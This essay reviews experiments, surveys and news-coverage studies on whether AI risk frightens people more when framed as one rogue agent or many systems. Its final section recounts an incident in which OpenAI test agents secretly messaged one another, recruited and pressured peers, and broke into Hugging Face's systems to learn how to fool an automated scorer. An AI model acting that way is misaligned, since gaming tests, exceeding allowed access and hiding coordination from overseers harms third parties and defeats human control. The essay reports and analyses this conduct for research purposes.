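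Research on enemies and research on robot groups conflict most over AIs that act separately. The enemy research suggests that people would find these AIs the hardest to bear, because there is nobody to watch or defeat. The robot research suggests that people would find them less threatening than a coordinated group. Both could be right, because the enemy studies measured how people felt about the world around them, while the robot studies measured how people felt about the robots.

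Readers who found the coordinated version more frightening might also be judging the danger correctly, since AIs that act together can do things that AIs acting separately can't.

Suppose the story of the three companies also said that their programs had secretly agreed to use up the grid's reserve. There would still be three AIs and two million people without power, but readers would probably find the programs more threatening. If Sullivan and colleagues are right, some readers would also feel a little safer about everything else.

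## What message experiments show about concern and policy support

Most of those predictions come from research on other subjects, such as elections and crime. Since 2024, several research teams have given people texts about AI and measured their reactions. None appears to have compared a takeover by one AI with a gradual loss of control to many AIs, so each study's relevance depends on what its texts did vary. Most teams measured concern, and fewer asked what people wanted governments to do.

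### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

The poll reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* came closest. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. The arguments included "competent non-aligned agents", about capable AI systems with the wrong goals, and "multi-agent dynamics", about competition.

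The argument about non-aligned agents raised people's estimates more than the one about competition, which was among the weakest of the eleven. This result doesn't favour the single-agent framing, because neither argument was about exactly one AI. The first refers to "agents", in the plural. The second, as summarised in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that competition can lead to results nobody wants, as with nuclear weapons in the 20th century, and that AI will make competition more intense. The competitors could be countries or companies as easily as AIs, so the poll compared an argument about dangerous machines with a general one about competition.

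The samples are also small. If the 500 people in the largest round were spread evenly, about 45 read each argument. In that round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. For a typical argument, that means about nine people raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so two or three people could change its place in the ranking. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the results for a dummy argument show how noisy it was. The dummy argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of catastrophe, but third from the top when people rated how compelling the arguments were.

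If the ranking means anything, it doesn't clearly favour either framing. The most effective arguments, such as "human non-alignment" and "catastrophic tools", were about what AI Impacts describes as normal human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about bad new agents ranked lower. This may give some support to people who want descriptions of the danger to include humans.

The poll's clearest result was that counterarguments changed how people responded. In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by about 1.3 points on average. The public usually hears more than one side of an argument about AI, so an effect that appears only without counterarguments may not matter much.

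### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. (Researchers who preregister an experiment publish their hypotheses before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.)

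Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

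The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, though the size of the increase depended partly on the response scale. On a 5-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a 10-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31 points. That is a smaller share of the scale, and it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

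Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a result that just missed significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

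As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction risk distracts individual readers from other harms, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If a government office moves ten staff from biased welfare algorithms to extinction risk, it has ten fewer people working on those algorithms, however worried the staff still are about them.

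These experiments can't isolate the effect of describing AI risk as one agent or as many systems. The existential headlines were about AI escaping human control, and present harms come from many companies' products, but the two sets of headlines also differed in how bad the outcome was, how soon it would come and how familiar it was. Any of these differences could affect responses more than the number of systems does.

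The experiments are also slightly relevant to Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, in which present harms build up into a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's analysis of the ratings indicated that people think of existential and immediate risks as distinct. People could still see a link between them, but a writer who wants readers to think of misinformation and lost jobs as early stages of a catastrophe may have to explain the connection.

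### Human-like wording and frightening content

A text about "one AI" differs from a text about "many AIs" in its wording and usually in its facts. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much each matters. They edited published articles about AI into two versions, one human-like and one plain. In one article, nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version.

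The editing also changed who was acting. In the human-like article on recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, the systems strongly influence what people buy, whereas in the plain article, companies use the systems to influence people. Brookings recommends nearly the same change to lawmakers.

Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computer science. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, and a fifth read about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people, 97 of them in the danger group.

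Hou and colleagues analysed the results with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that a text had an effect and that it had none. A factor of 7 for no effect means that the data are seven times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one of roughly the size they had in mind. They treated anything below 3 as inconclusive.

Human-like wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, readers of the human-like articles scored 0.03 points higher on fear of losing control, on a 5-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 7.1 in favour of no effect. The difference for AI's overall impact on society was also about 0.03, with a Bayes factor of 8.2 in favour of no effect. The evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The twelve include how people ranked the responsibility of the user,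 the developer and the AI, which fits the weak result of Petersen and Almor's chatbot study.

These results don't prove that the effect is exactly zero. Given the spread of the answers, a true difference of a tenth of a point in fear of losing control would fit the data about as well. Years of reading about AIs that "think" and "want" could also have an effect, even if half an hour of reading had little or none.

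The text about danger combined extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on models that resorted to blackmail in simulated companies. It had clear effects. This table gives the average change in each group's answers on 5-point scales. Positive numbers mean more fear of losing control, more trust in safety testing and a more favorable view of AI's effect on society.

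| What people read | Fear of losing control | Trust in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| The dangers of AI | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

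The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a change in the danger group's view of AI's effect on society and 37 for a change in its trust in safety testing. The evidence for a change in fear of losing control was inconclusive, and the group's average fell slightly. It would be surprising if reading pages of warnings about rogue AI did not increase that fear.

This is mostly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, to avoid repeating themselves. Beforehand, people rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they rated much stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect, but it fell least among people who had read about danger. All five groups started between 3.17 and 3.23. Afterwards, the danger group averaged 3.07, readers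 of the language-model articles about 2.85, and readers of the recommendation-system articles about 2.47. Hou and colleagues looked only at the change within the danger group, but the comparison between groups suggests that reading about danger made people more afraid of losing control, by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

The same averages show another result, which Hou and colleagues don't discuss. People who had just read about recommendation systems were nearly 0.4 points less afraid of losing control of AI than people who had just read about language models, while the wording changed this fear by only 0.03 points. Presumably, someone who has spent half an hour reading about how Amazon suggests phone cases pictures a similar system when a question mentions "AI systems", and can easily imagine switching it off.

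This matters for comparing the two framings because their blackout stories involve different kinds of AI. In the single-agent story, a system outwits its operators. The distributed story involves a demand forecaster, a trading program and a charging scheduler, which are closer to Amazon's software. If readers found the distributed story less frightening, the reason could be the mundane jobs of its three programs, and three scheming chatbots might frighten them as much as one.

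The danger text described both one AI and many, so it can't show which is more frightening. It included warnings about a rogue AI that evades attempts to turn it off, technology companies racing each other, and models from every major developer that misbehaved in tests, each acting alone. Hou and colleagues included the text to check that one reading session could change views at all. They had reason to expect it could, since Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen had already reported in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI.

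### An hour with the single-agent case

Five headlines or a few pages can convey only part of an argument that fills a book. In March 2026, Nate Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, in a 13-minute talk followed by a 35-minute conversation and questions from the audience. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, moderated and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

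The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. The average rose 12 points among those who said they had previously heard little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

There was no control group, so some of the rise may come from answering the same question twice, or from politeness towards the speaker they had just heard. The speaker was also one of the two people who ran the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and their median answer before the talk was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

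Still, a rise of six points is modest for an hour with one of the argument's best-known advocates. It shows that people new to the subject can find the argument persuasive, but not that they would find it more persuasive than rival arguments, because nobody gave a comparable audience an hour on gradual disempowerment.

### From concern to policy

People can become more worried without wanting different policies, as Sahn and colleagues found in a study of domestic issues. Experiments on AI provide less evidence about policy support than about concern. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI regulation and for a petition on responsible AI development, but their article reports effects only on beliefs about risk.

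At Harvard, the share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Agreeing with this statement is closer to holding a policy view than estimating a probability is, but people can call something a priority without giving anything up. Since 93% had agreed at least somewhat beforehand, there was little room for agreement to rise. The question also didn't distinguish listeners who wanted to ban superintelligence from those who wanted more research on making it safe.

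Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans, four at a time. People chose the message most likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. Each person did this for 15 different sets. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst.

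The method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message important. But it only produces a ranking, so one theme would have come last whether all 18 messages or none of them would have led people to visit their representative's office. People were also predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions are not reliable.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in its own five-country survey, and the team argues for building a public movement around those themes. They also worry about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they wrote all the messages, and with only three per theme, one weak message could change a theme's result. A message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it lowered the result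 for the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked that theme as best and worst about equally often.

Their summary also goes a little beyond their results. They call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The strength of the jobs theme may be less useful to campaigners than it looks, because people in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of the threat as political. They tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

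Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of the existential messages partly by saying that "diffuse or long-term threats" don't hold people's attention. But in the debate over the two framings, the rogue superintelligence is the focused threat, and job loss is diffuse because it comes from thousands of employers buying software. The messages about job loss still worked better. Readers of the successful messages could imagine the harm happening to them or their families. If that is why those messages worked, a distributed danger can also motivate people, provided that it affects a specific part of their lives. "The systems that run your town's power, water and wages no longer need anyone you can vote for" might work better than a message about a rogue AI or an explanation of feedback loops, though nobody has tested it.

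Telling people that AI will soon take jobs seems to do little to raise their concern. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and his co-author Zhang had Americans read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. Some read that this would happen by 2026, some by 2030 and some by 2060, while a control group saw no date. Participants then separately rated their worry about losing their jobs and their support for policies such as limits on automation. Even the 2026 date failed to alarm them, and Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn".

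This is only partial evidence about the speed row in the comparison of the two blackouts, because when a danger arrives is different from how fast it unfolds. A takeover could be 30 years away and last four minutes. But if moving the loss of one's own job from 2060 to 2026 makes so little difference, a writer can't count on "four minutes" and "a summer" to make much difference either.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI's economic effects and what they wanted governments to do. They also recorded whether people signed real petitions on Change.org, which is better evidence than a promise to sign. They found widespread pessimism about what AI will do to jobs and substantial demand for government action, and tried to explain why AI has still not become a strongly polarising political issue. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly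 report that about 60% of people in polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but rank AI low against problems such as war and unemployment. High concern can therefore coexist with little political pressure, and a framing that raises concern slightly further may not change that.

None of these studies asked people to choose between the policies that go with the two framings, such as emergency shutdown powers for a single agent and shared liability for many systems. A text could shift support from one kind of policy to the other without changing overall support for regulation, much as the "virus" metaphor was supposed to shift support from policing to social reform. Questions about "more regulation" or a "global priority" would not measure that shift.

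Trippenbach and colleagues think the choice of topic may not matter much for policy, because laws that people demand for everyday reasons can also protect against catastrophe. A law passed after a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help with a rogue superintelligence. They admit that politicians could instead pass only age limits on chatbots. Another weakness in the argument is that tests before release examine one product at a time, so they would help more with the first version of the blackout than with the second, in which each program worked as its owner intended.

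### Superintelligence and ceding control in surveys

Ordinary surveys are weaker evidence than experiments, because everyone answers the same questions and nobody varies the text. They can at least show how people rate a single-agent danger next to a distributed one. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about each of 16 things, from "not at all" (0) to "extremely" (4). Travis M., in *Study Report*, gives the results. Two of the items correspond roughly to the two framings:

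- *Ceding of more and more control to AIs* was about automated systems taking over more and more functions of society, so that people have less say over decisions and the future. It ranked 7th.
- *Superintelligence* was about "an AI" that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully. It ranked 13th.

Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three concerns, followed by job elimination. Only the suffering of AI systems averaged below 2, the rating for "somewhat concerned".

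People were more concerned about the distributed danger than about the single agent, the opposite of what the AI Impacts poll seemed to show. The gap may not be large. Travis M. warns that many items next to each other in the ranking are too close to tell apart, and describes everything between the top few and AI suffering as a broad middle group.

The wording also favours the distributed item. The short definition of superintelligence describes it as a "hypothetical scenario", while the longer description of ceding control presents it as already happening, in the choice of advertisements and the next YouTube video. The word "concerned" covers both how likely a danger is and how bad it would be, so someone who thinks superintelligence would be far worse than ceding control but probably won't arrive could sensibly give it the lower score.

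Superintelligence wasn't purely a single-agent item either. Half of the participants saw only the short definitions, while the other half also read a longer description, which said that the AI might have a billion copies working closely together with exactly the same goals. The reported results don't isolate the effect of describing a coordinated billion AIs instead of one, because the longer text also added other details, including the end of all life on Earth, and Travis M. reports only the combined effect of the longer texts across all 16 items. Concern was 0.14 points higher on average among people who read the longer texts, which could be chance.

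Travis M. also found that people who were worried about one item tended to be worried about the rest. The average correlation between any two items was 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Much of the variation in answers about superintelligence therefore reflects how people feel about AI in general. Any effect of describing one AI or many would have to be detectable beyond that general attitude.

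In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), voters and experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks separately, which avoids the ambiguity of the word "concerned". In one item, radically advanced AI "overtakes existing global governments" and rules in a way most of humanity finds unacceptable. In another, AI causes civilisation to collapse, for example because people automate food production and distribution, lose control of the supply and starve.

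The first of these is much closer to the single-agent story and the second to the distributed one, but their outcomes also differ. A government survives in the first, possibly one that watches everybody, while the second involves famine and no government. People who rated the collapse as having the greater impact would be judging famine to be worse than surveillance. Neither item specifies how many AIs there are. "Advanced AI" can mean one system or a million, so respondents have to assume a number.

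### What follows for the number of agents

These studies suggest a rough limit on how much the number of AIs is likely to affect concern. The danger text left Hou and colleagues' readers about half a point more negative about AI's effect on society than the neutral articles did, on a 5-point scale. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, existential headlines raised ratings by about a quarter of a point compared with no headlines. An experiment on the number of AIs would compare two frightening texts, which should usually differ less in their effect than a frightening text and a neutral one. The exception would be if readers didn't find one of the texts frightening at all, which is a real possibility for a story about three dull programs from three companies.

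When two descriptions fit the same facts, such as "one AI running at a thousand substations" and "a thousand AIs running the same software", the experiment on human-like wording is probably the best guide, and it suggests that the choice between them makes almost no difference. It is an imperfect guide because "a thousand AIs" may change what people picture in a way that "the model thinks" does not.

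The evidence is mixed on which framing worries people more. Non-aligned agents did better than multi-agent dynamics in the AI Impacts poll, but ceding control did better than superintelligence at Clearer Thinking, and jobs did better than extinction in the message test. Each result can be explained by something other than the number of agents, such as how vague the argument was, how likely the danger sounded or how closely it related to the reader's own life. These features are probably more useful to a writer than the number of AIs, since at least some evidence suggests they matter.

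There is less evidence about policy support. Nobody has shown that people who read about one AI want different laws from people who read about many. A campaigner would be guessing to say that the single-agent story wins support for shutdown powers, or that the distributed story wins support for making several companies share the costs.

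## How news coverage describes AI danger, and the Hugging Face incident of 2026

Most people get their descriptions of AI risk from the news, and several research teams have measured what those descriptions contain. None of the teams appears to have counted how often journalists describe one dangerous AI and how often they describe many, so the evidence is indirect and comes from studies of other questions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and journalists had to choose how many AIs to mention in their headlines.

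### What researchers have counted in AI news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the AI risks mentioned in English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified the harms that each article linked to AI and sorted them into seven categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of risks. It found at least one harm in 12,385 articles. About 36% of these articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as job losses, and 33% covered malicious use, such as scams.

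Rogue AI falls under the category for safety, failures and limitations, which appeared in no more than 21.4% of articles in any country. Because that category also includes ordinary malfunctions and chatbots with weak safety rules, rogue AI probably featured in well under a fifth of the articles.

Distributed dangers are harder to find because they have no category of their own. The version of the taxonomy that Allaham and colleagues used has entries for competition between AI developers and for people losing their autonomy, but none for AI systems interacting with one another. Gradual disempowerment would fall partly under socioeconomic harm, which got the most coverage, and partly under human-computer interaction, which got the least (9.3%) and which GPT-4o recognised least reliably. Distributed danger may therefore get more coverage than rogue AI if lost jobs count as an example of it,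 but it gets very little if only a loss of control over institutions counts.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied the grammar of sentences in 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A program labelled the role that AI played in 49,120 sentences. It labelled AI as a tool that someone uses about seven times as often as it labelled AI as something that acts on purpose, and neither label became significantly more or less common after the launch. The ratio is only a rough guide to how often the news describes AI as an agent, because other labels, such as creator and helper, also cast AI as an actor.

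These labels don't show how many AIs a sentence was about. The filter that found mentions of AI treated "AI", "an AI" and "the AIs" alike. Even a careful reader would often struggle to tell, because English speakers use "AI" as a mass noun, much like "electricity". For example, "AI threatens jobs" could refer to one system or many.

Ryazanov and colleagues also found that the share of articles containing language about risk, harm, weapons or crime rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after the launch. Two people read 200 sentences with such language from each period. One counted 70 that presented AI as the source of danger before the launch and 128 after it, and the other counted 62 and 135. Sentences about extinction or danger to humanity became more common, but fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences presenting AI as the source of danger. The largest group after the launch, with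 56 sentences by one count and 61 by the other, was about broad or unspecified danger. Readers of those sentences would have had to imagine the dangerous AI for themselves, including whether there was one or many.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had two language models state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI and reduce it to a few keywords. The articles came from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and appeared between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a moral of caution, with keywords such as "risk" or "accountability". Allowing for the more negative tone of the North American articles reduced the gap to 5.0 points. Among another 4,000 articles mainly about other subjects, the North American ones were also more negative in tone, so Piper and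 Pearman conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of North American news.

The prompts in the paper's appendix cast some doubt on this, because they are about how a story represents *AI*, not how negative the story is as a whole. If Piper and Pearman also used them for the comparison articles, those articles can't show that North American news is negative in general. Adjusting for a negative picture of AI would also remove part of the difference they were trying to explain.

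Readers could draw the same caution from either version of the blackout, which is not to hand a power grid to software that nobody can control. But the keywords most typical of North American coverage include "greed" and "exploitation", which are usually accusations against people and companies. This is weak evidence that news stories already blame the people that critics of machine-centred wording want named.

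Two other large studies don't settle the question either. Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared frames, sentiment and trends in 12 countries, and Piper and Pearman cite them as finding North American coverage relatively negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classified their framing by time and by whether it was positive or negative. Neither classification would separate a story about one AI from a story about many.

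The collections with known dates all end by July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident. The incident shows that one number per article would not be enough to measure the two framings. A researcher would have to record at least how many running copies, models and developers each article describes.

### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI-driven attack had breached its systems, but it did not know who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with looser safeguards than its public products have. The known damage was limited. OpenAI's models obtained some credentials and private data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts.

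The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

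On 8 July OpenAI started a set of tests using tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents were working on problems that had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. Early reports said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),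 its version of the scorer never checked whether answers had been obtained improperly, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

### From "an AI model" to "agents"

OpenAI (2026) titled its 21 July announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which names two companies but no attacker. On the same day, Kahn and Forlini (2026) referred to AI "models" in the plural in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, but their article used "the attacking AI agent" when describing what Hugging Face had known a few days earlier.

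Other writers then used the singular. On 22 July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, described the attacker as "an autonomous agent", and the article's search-engine title called it "OpenAI's rogue agent". Two days later, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) used the singular in its title but "models" and "agents" in its text. Booth noted that the public did not yet know whether they had worked in unison, so the singular may partly have been a guess. The singular was still in use on 29 July, when Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped investigate the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

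On 5 August two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been leaving messages for one another. Forlini (2026) reported the talk the next day in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*. On 26 August OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports. OpenAI's report described agents that had called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", words that make a group seem more like a single unit. The programmer Simon Willison called the size of the "agent swarm" the biggest revelation of the outside report.

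However, the wording did not simply change from singular to plural. Forlini (2026) gave the figures of 1,200 and 700 under the headline *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Within about five weeks, headlines on the same reporter's articles had referred to "AI models", "agents" and "rogue AI", though editors often write the headlines. Another headline of 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was about the company's conduct.

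These are a few articles from a few outlets, and nobody seems to have counted the coverage as a whole. Journalists also learned new facts in August, so a change in wording doesn't necessarily mean they changed how they think about AI. But the examples show that reporters could describe the same event in the singular, in the plural, or as something a company did.

A description of many agents can still make the danger sound like one AI. According to Forlini's report on the Black Hat talk, during training in May the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself", which might lead a reader to picture an AI that multiplied on its own initiative. Wijk and colleagues write that in July, OpenAI's experiments launched the agents. Both describe many agents from one model, but only the second makes clear that a company decided to run them.

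Most of these headlines name OpenAI, so there is little sign here that machine-centred wording obscures the companies involved, as Brookings warned it can. This may be because OpenAI admitted its role, and a case in which a company denied responsibility would be a harder test. Writers can name both the machine and its maker, as Booth's headline does by describing a company that lost control and a single AI that escaped it.

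### Was it "rogue"?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". He told Stokel-Walker that the AI had done what OpenAI asked, and had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that the word fitted behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not that it meant the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also disputed that the AI had simply followed instructions, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

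Both men spoke in July, before the detailed reports came out. The later evidence supports Hobbhahn's version more than Woodward's. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task and joined it anyway, which is hard to describe as just doing what they were asked. But there is no sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face, and most of their effort went into passing a test that OpenAI had set them.

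"Rogue" can also suggest that the company had no part in the attack, but several experts in the same article criticised OpenAI. Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far, and Stephen Casper of Harvard said OpenAI appeared to have contained and monitored it poorly. OpenAI later reported that an internal team had seen some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was.

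### One agent or hundreds?

The two invented blackouts differed in six ways. On those six features, the real incident is a mixture of both.

| Feature | The Hugging Face incident | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | About 1,200 exchanged messages; about 700 joined the attack | Many systems |
| Distinct models | Two, one of which did most of it | One agent |
| Developers | One | One agent |
| Speed | Several days, after weeks of related behaviour | In between |
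| Intent | The agents meant to break in | One agent |
| Notice | Hugging Face saw the attack, but OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were responsible | In between |

Someone who counts models can therefore say that "an AI model" hacked Hugging Face, while someone who counts instances can say that 700 AIs did. The first statement omits a minor participant, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is otherwise fair. The incident is a real counterpart to the thousand substations running copies of the same software.

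The agents' behaviour gives some reason to treat them as one agent. They shared a goal, divided up the work and followed conventions for managing shared resources, such as asking others to hold off. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments during the periods when it was active. Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tests, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do.

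But the coordinator didn't control the whole group. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, only nine had received work that traced back to it, directly or through other agents. Some agents had to recruit volunteers for the risky experiments, and sometimes pressured them. Others ignored requests to stop interfering with someone else's work. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

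A few agents refused to take part. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers, judged this "clearly unethical" and declined to join. But of 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. These agents came from at most two models, so they probably responded alike for the same reason that copies of a model share flaws. If hundreds of agents are each inclined to help other agents, they could act as if they shared a purpose without any central plan.

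OpenAI also describes one agent influencing another. An agent paused after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission to continue. The first agent might have found another excuse if it had been alone, but a description of one misbehaving AI would leave out the second agent's message.

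OpenAI lists four behaviours that contributed to the incident. Two of them, cheating for a higher score and persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, could occur in a single agent. The other two, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals, require at least two agents. Training a model to stop when a task is impossible would therefore help with an agent working alone, while training it to distrust instructions from other agents and testing agents together matter only when there are several.

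The incident also makes more plausible Karnofsky's assumption that a large population of AI copies would work together, since these copies did so even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But many of them faced the same problem of how to pass an impossible test. OpenAI also believes the behaviour started because it trains agents to collaborate on some other tasks. Copies working for competing customers might have had much less reason to help one another.

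The case provides even less evidence about the three companies in the distributed blackout, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore begin stopping the tests on 19 July without anyone else's permission, examine the agents' reasoning, and give outsiders more than a thousand transcripts. If the agents had belonged to three firms, each firm would have had only part of the record and could have switched off only its own agents.

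### What focus groups made of it

Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, happened to be running focus groups on AI risk at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

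The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer struck people as implausible scaremongering.

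Participants in the second round also mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *Star Trek*. In most of these films, one artificial mind causes the trouble, even where it commands many machines. The exception is *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and household appliances all turn on people. The new script had itself mentioned "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and Engagious acknowledges that this may have prompted the references. They are therefore only weak evidence that people think of a single villain when they hear about an AI incident.

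The summary describes the incident as an OpenAI "model" that escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception. If the script used similar words, participants heard something close to the single-agent version. Both August sessions took place before the reports of 26 August, so participants could not have heard that about 700 agents took part, and nobody knows whether that figure would have frightened them more.

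These two rounds can't show how much of the change in reaction was due to the incident. The second group may have been easier to persuade, and two or three weeks of other news had passed. The second script also acknowledged the Hollywood comparison and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that it is dehumanising. Engagious could have ruled out the differences in people and timing by randomly assigning people to the two scripts on the same day. To isolate the incident, it would also have had to keep the rest of the script the same.

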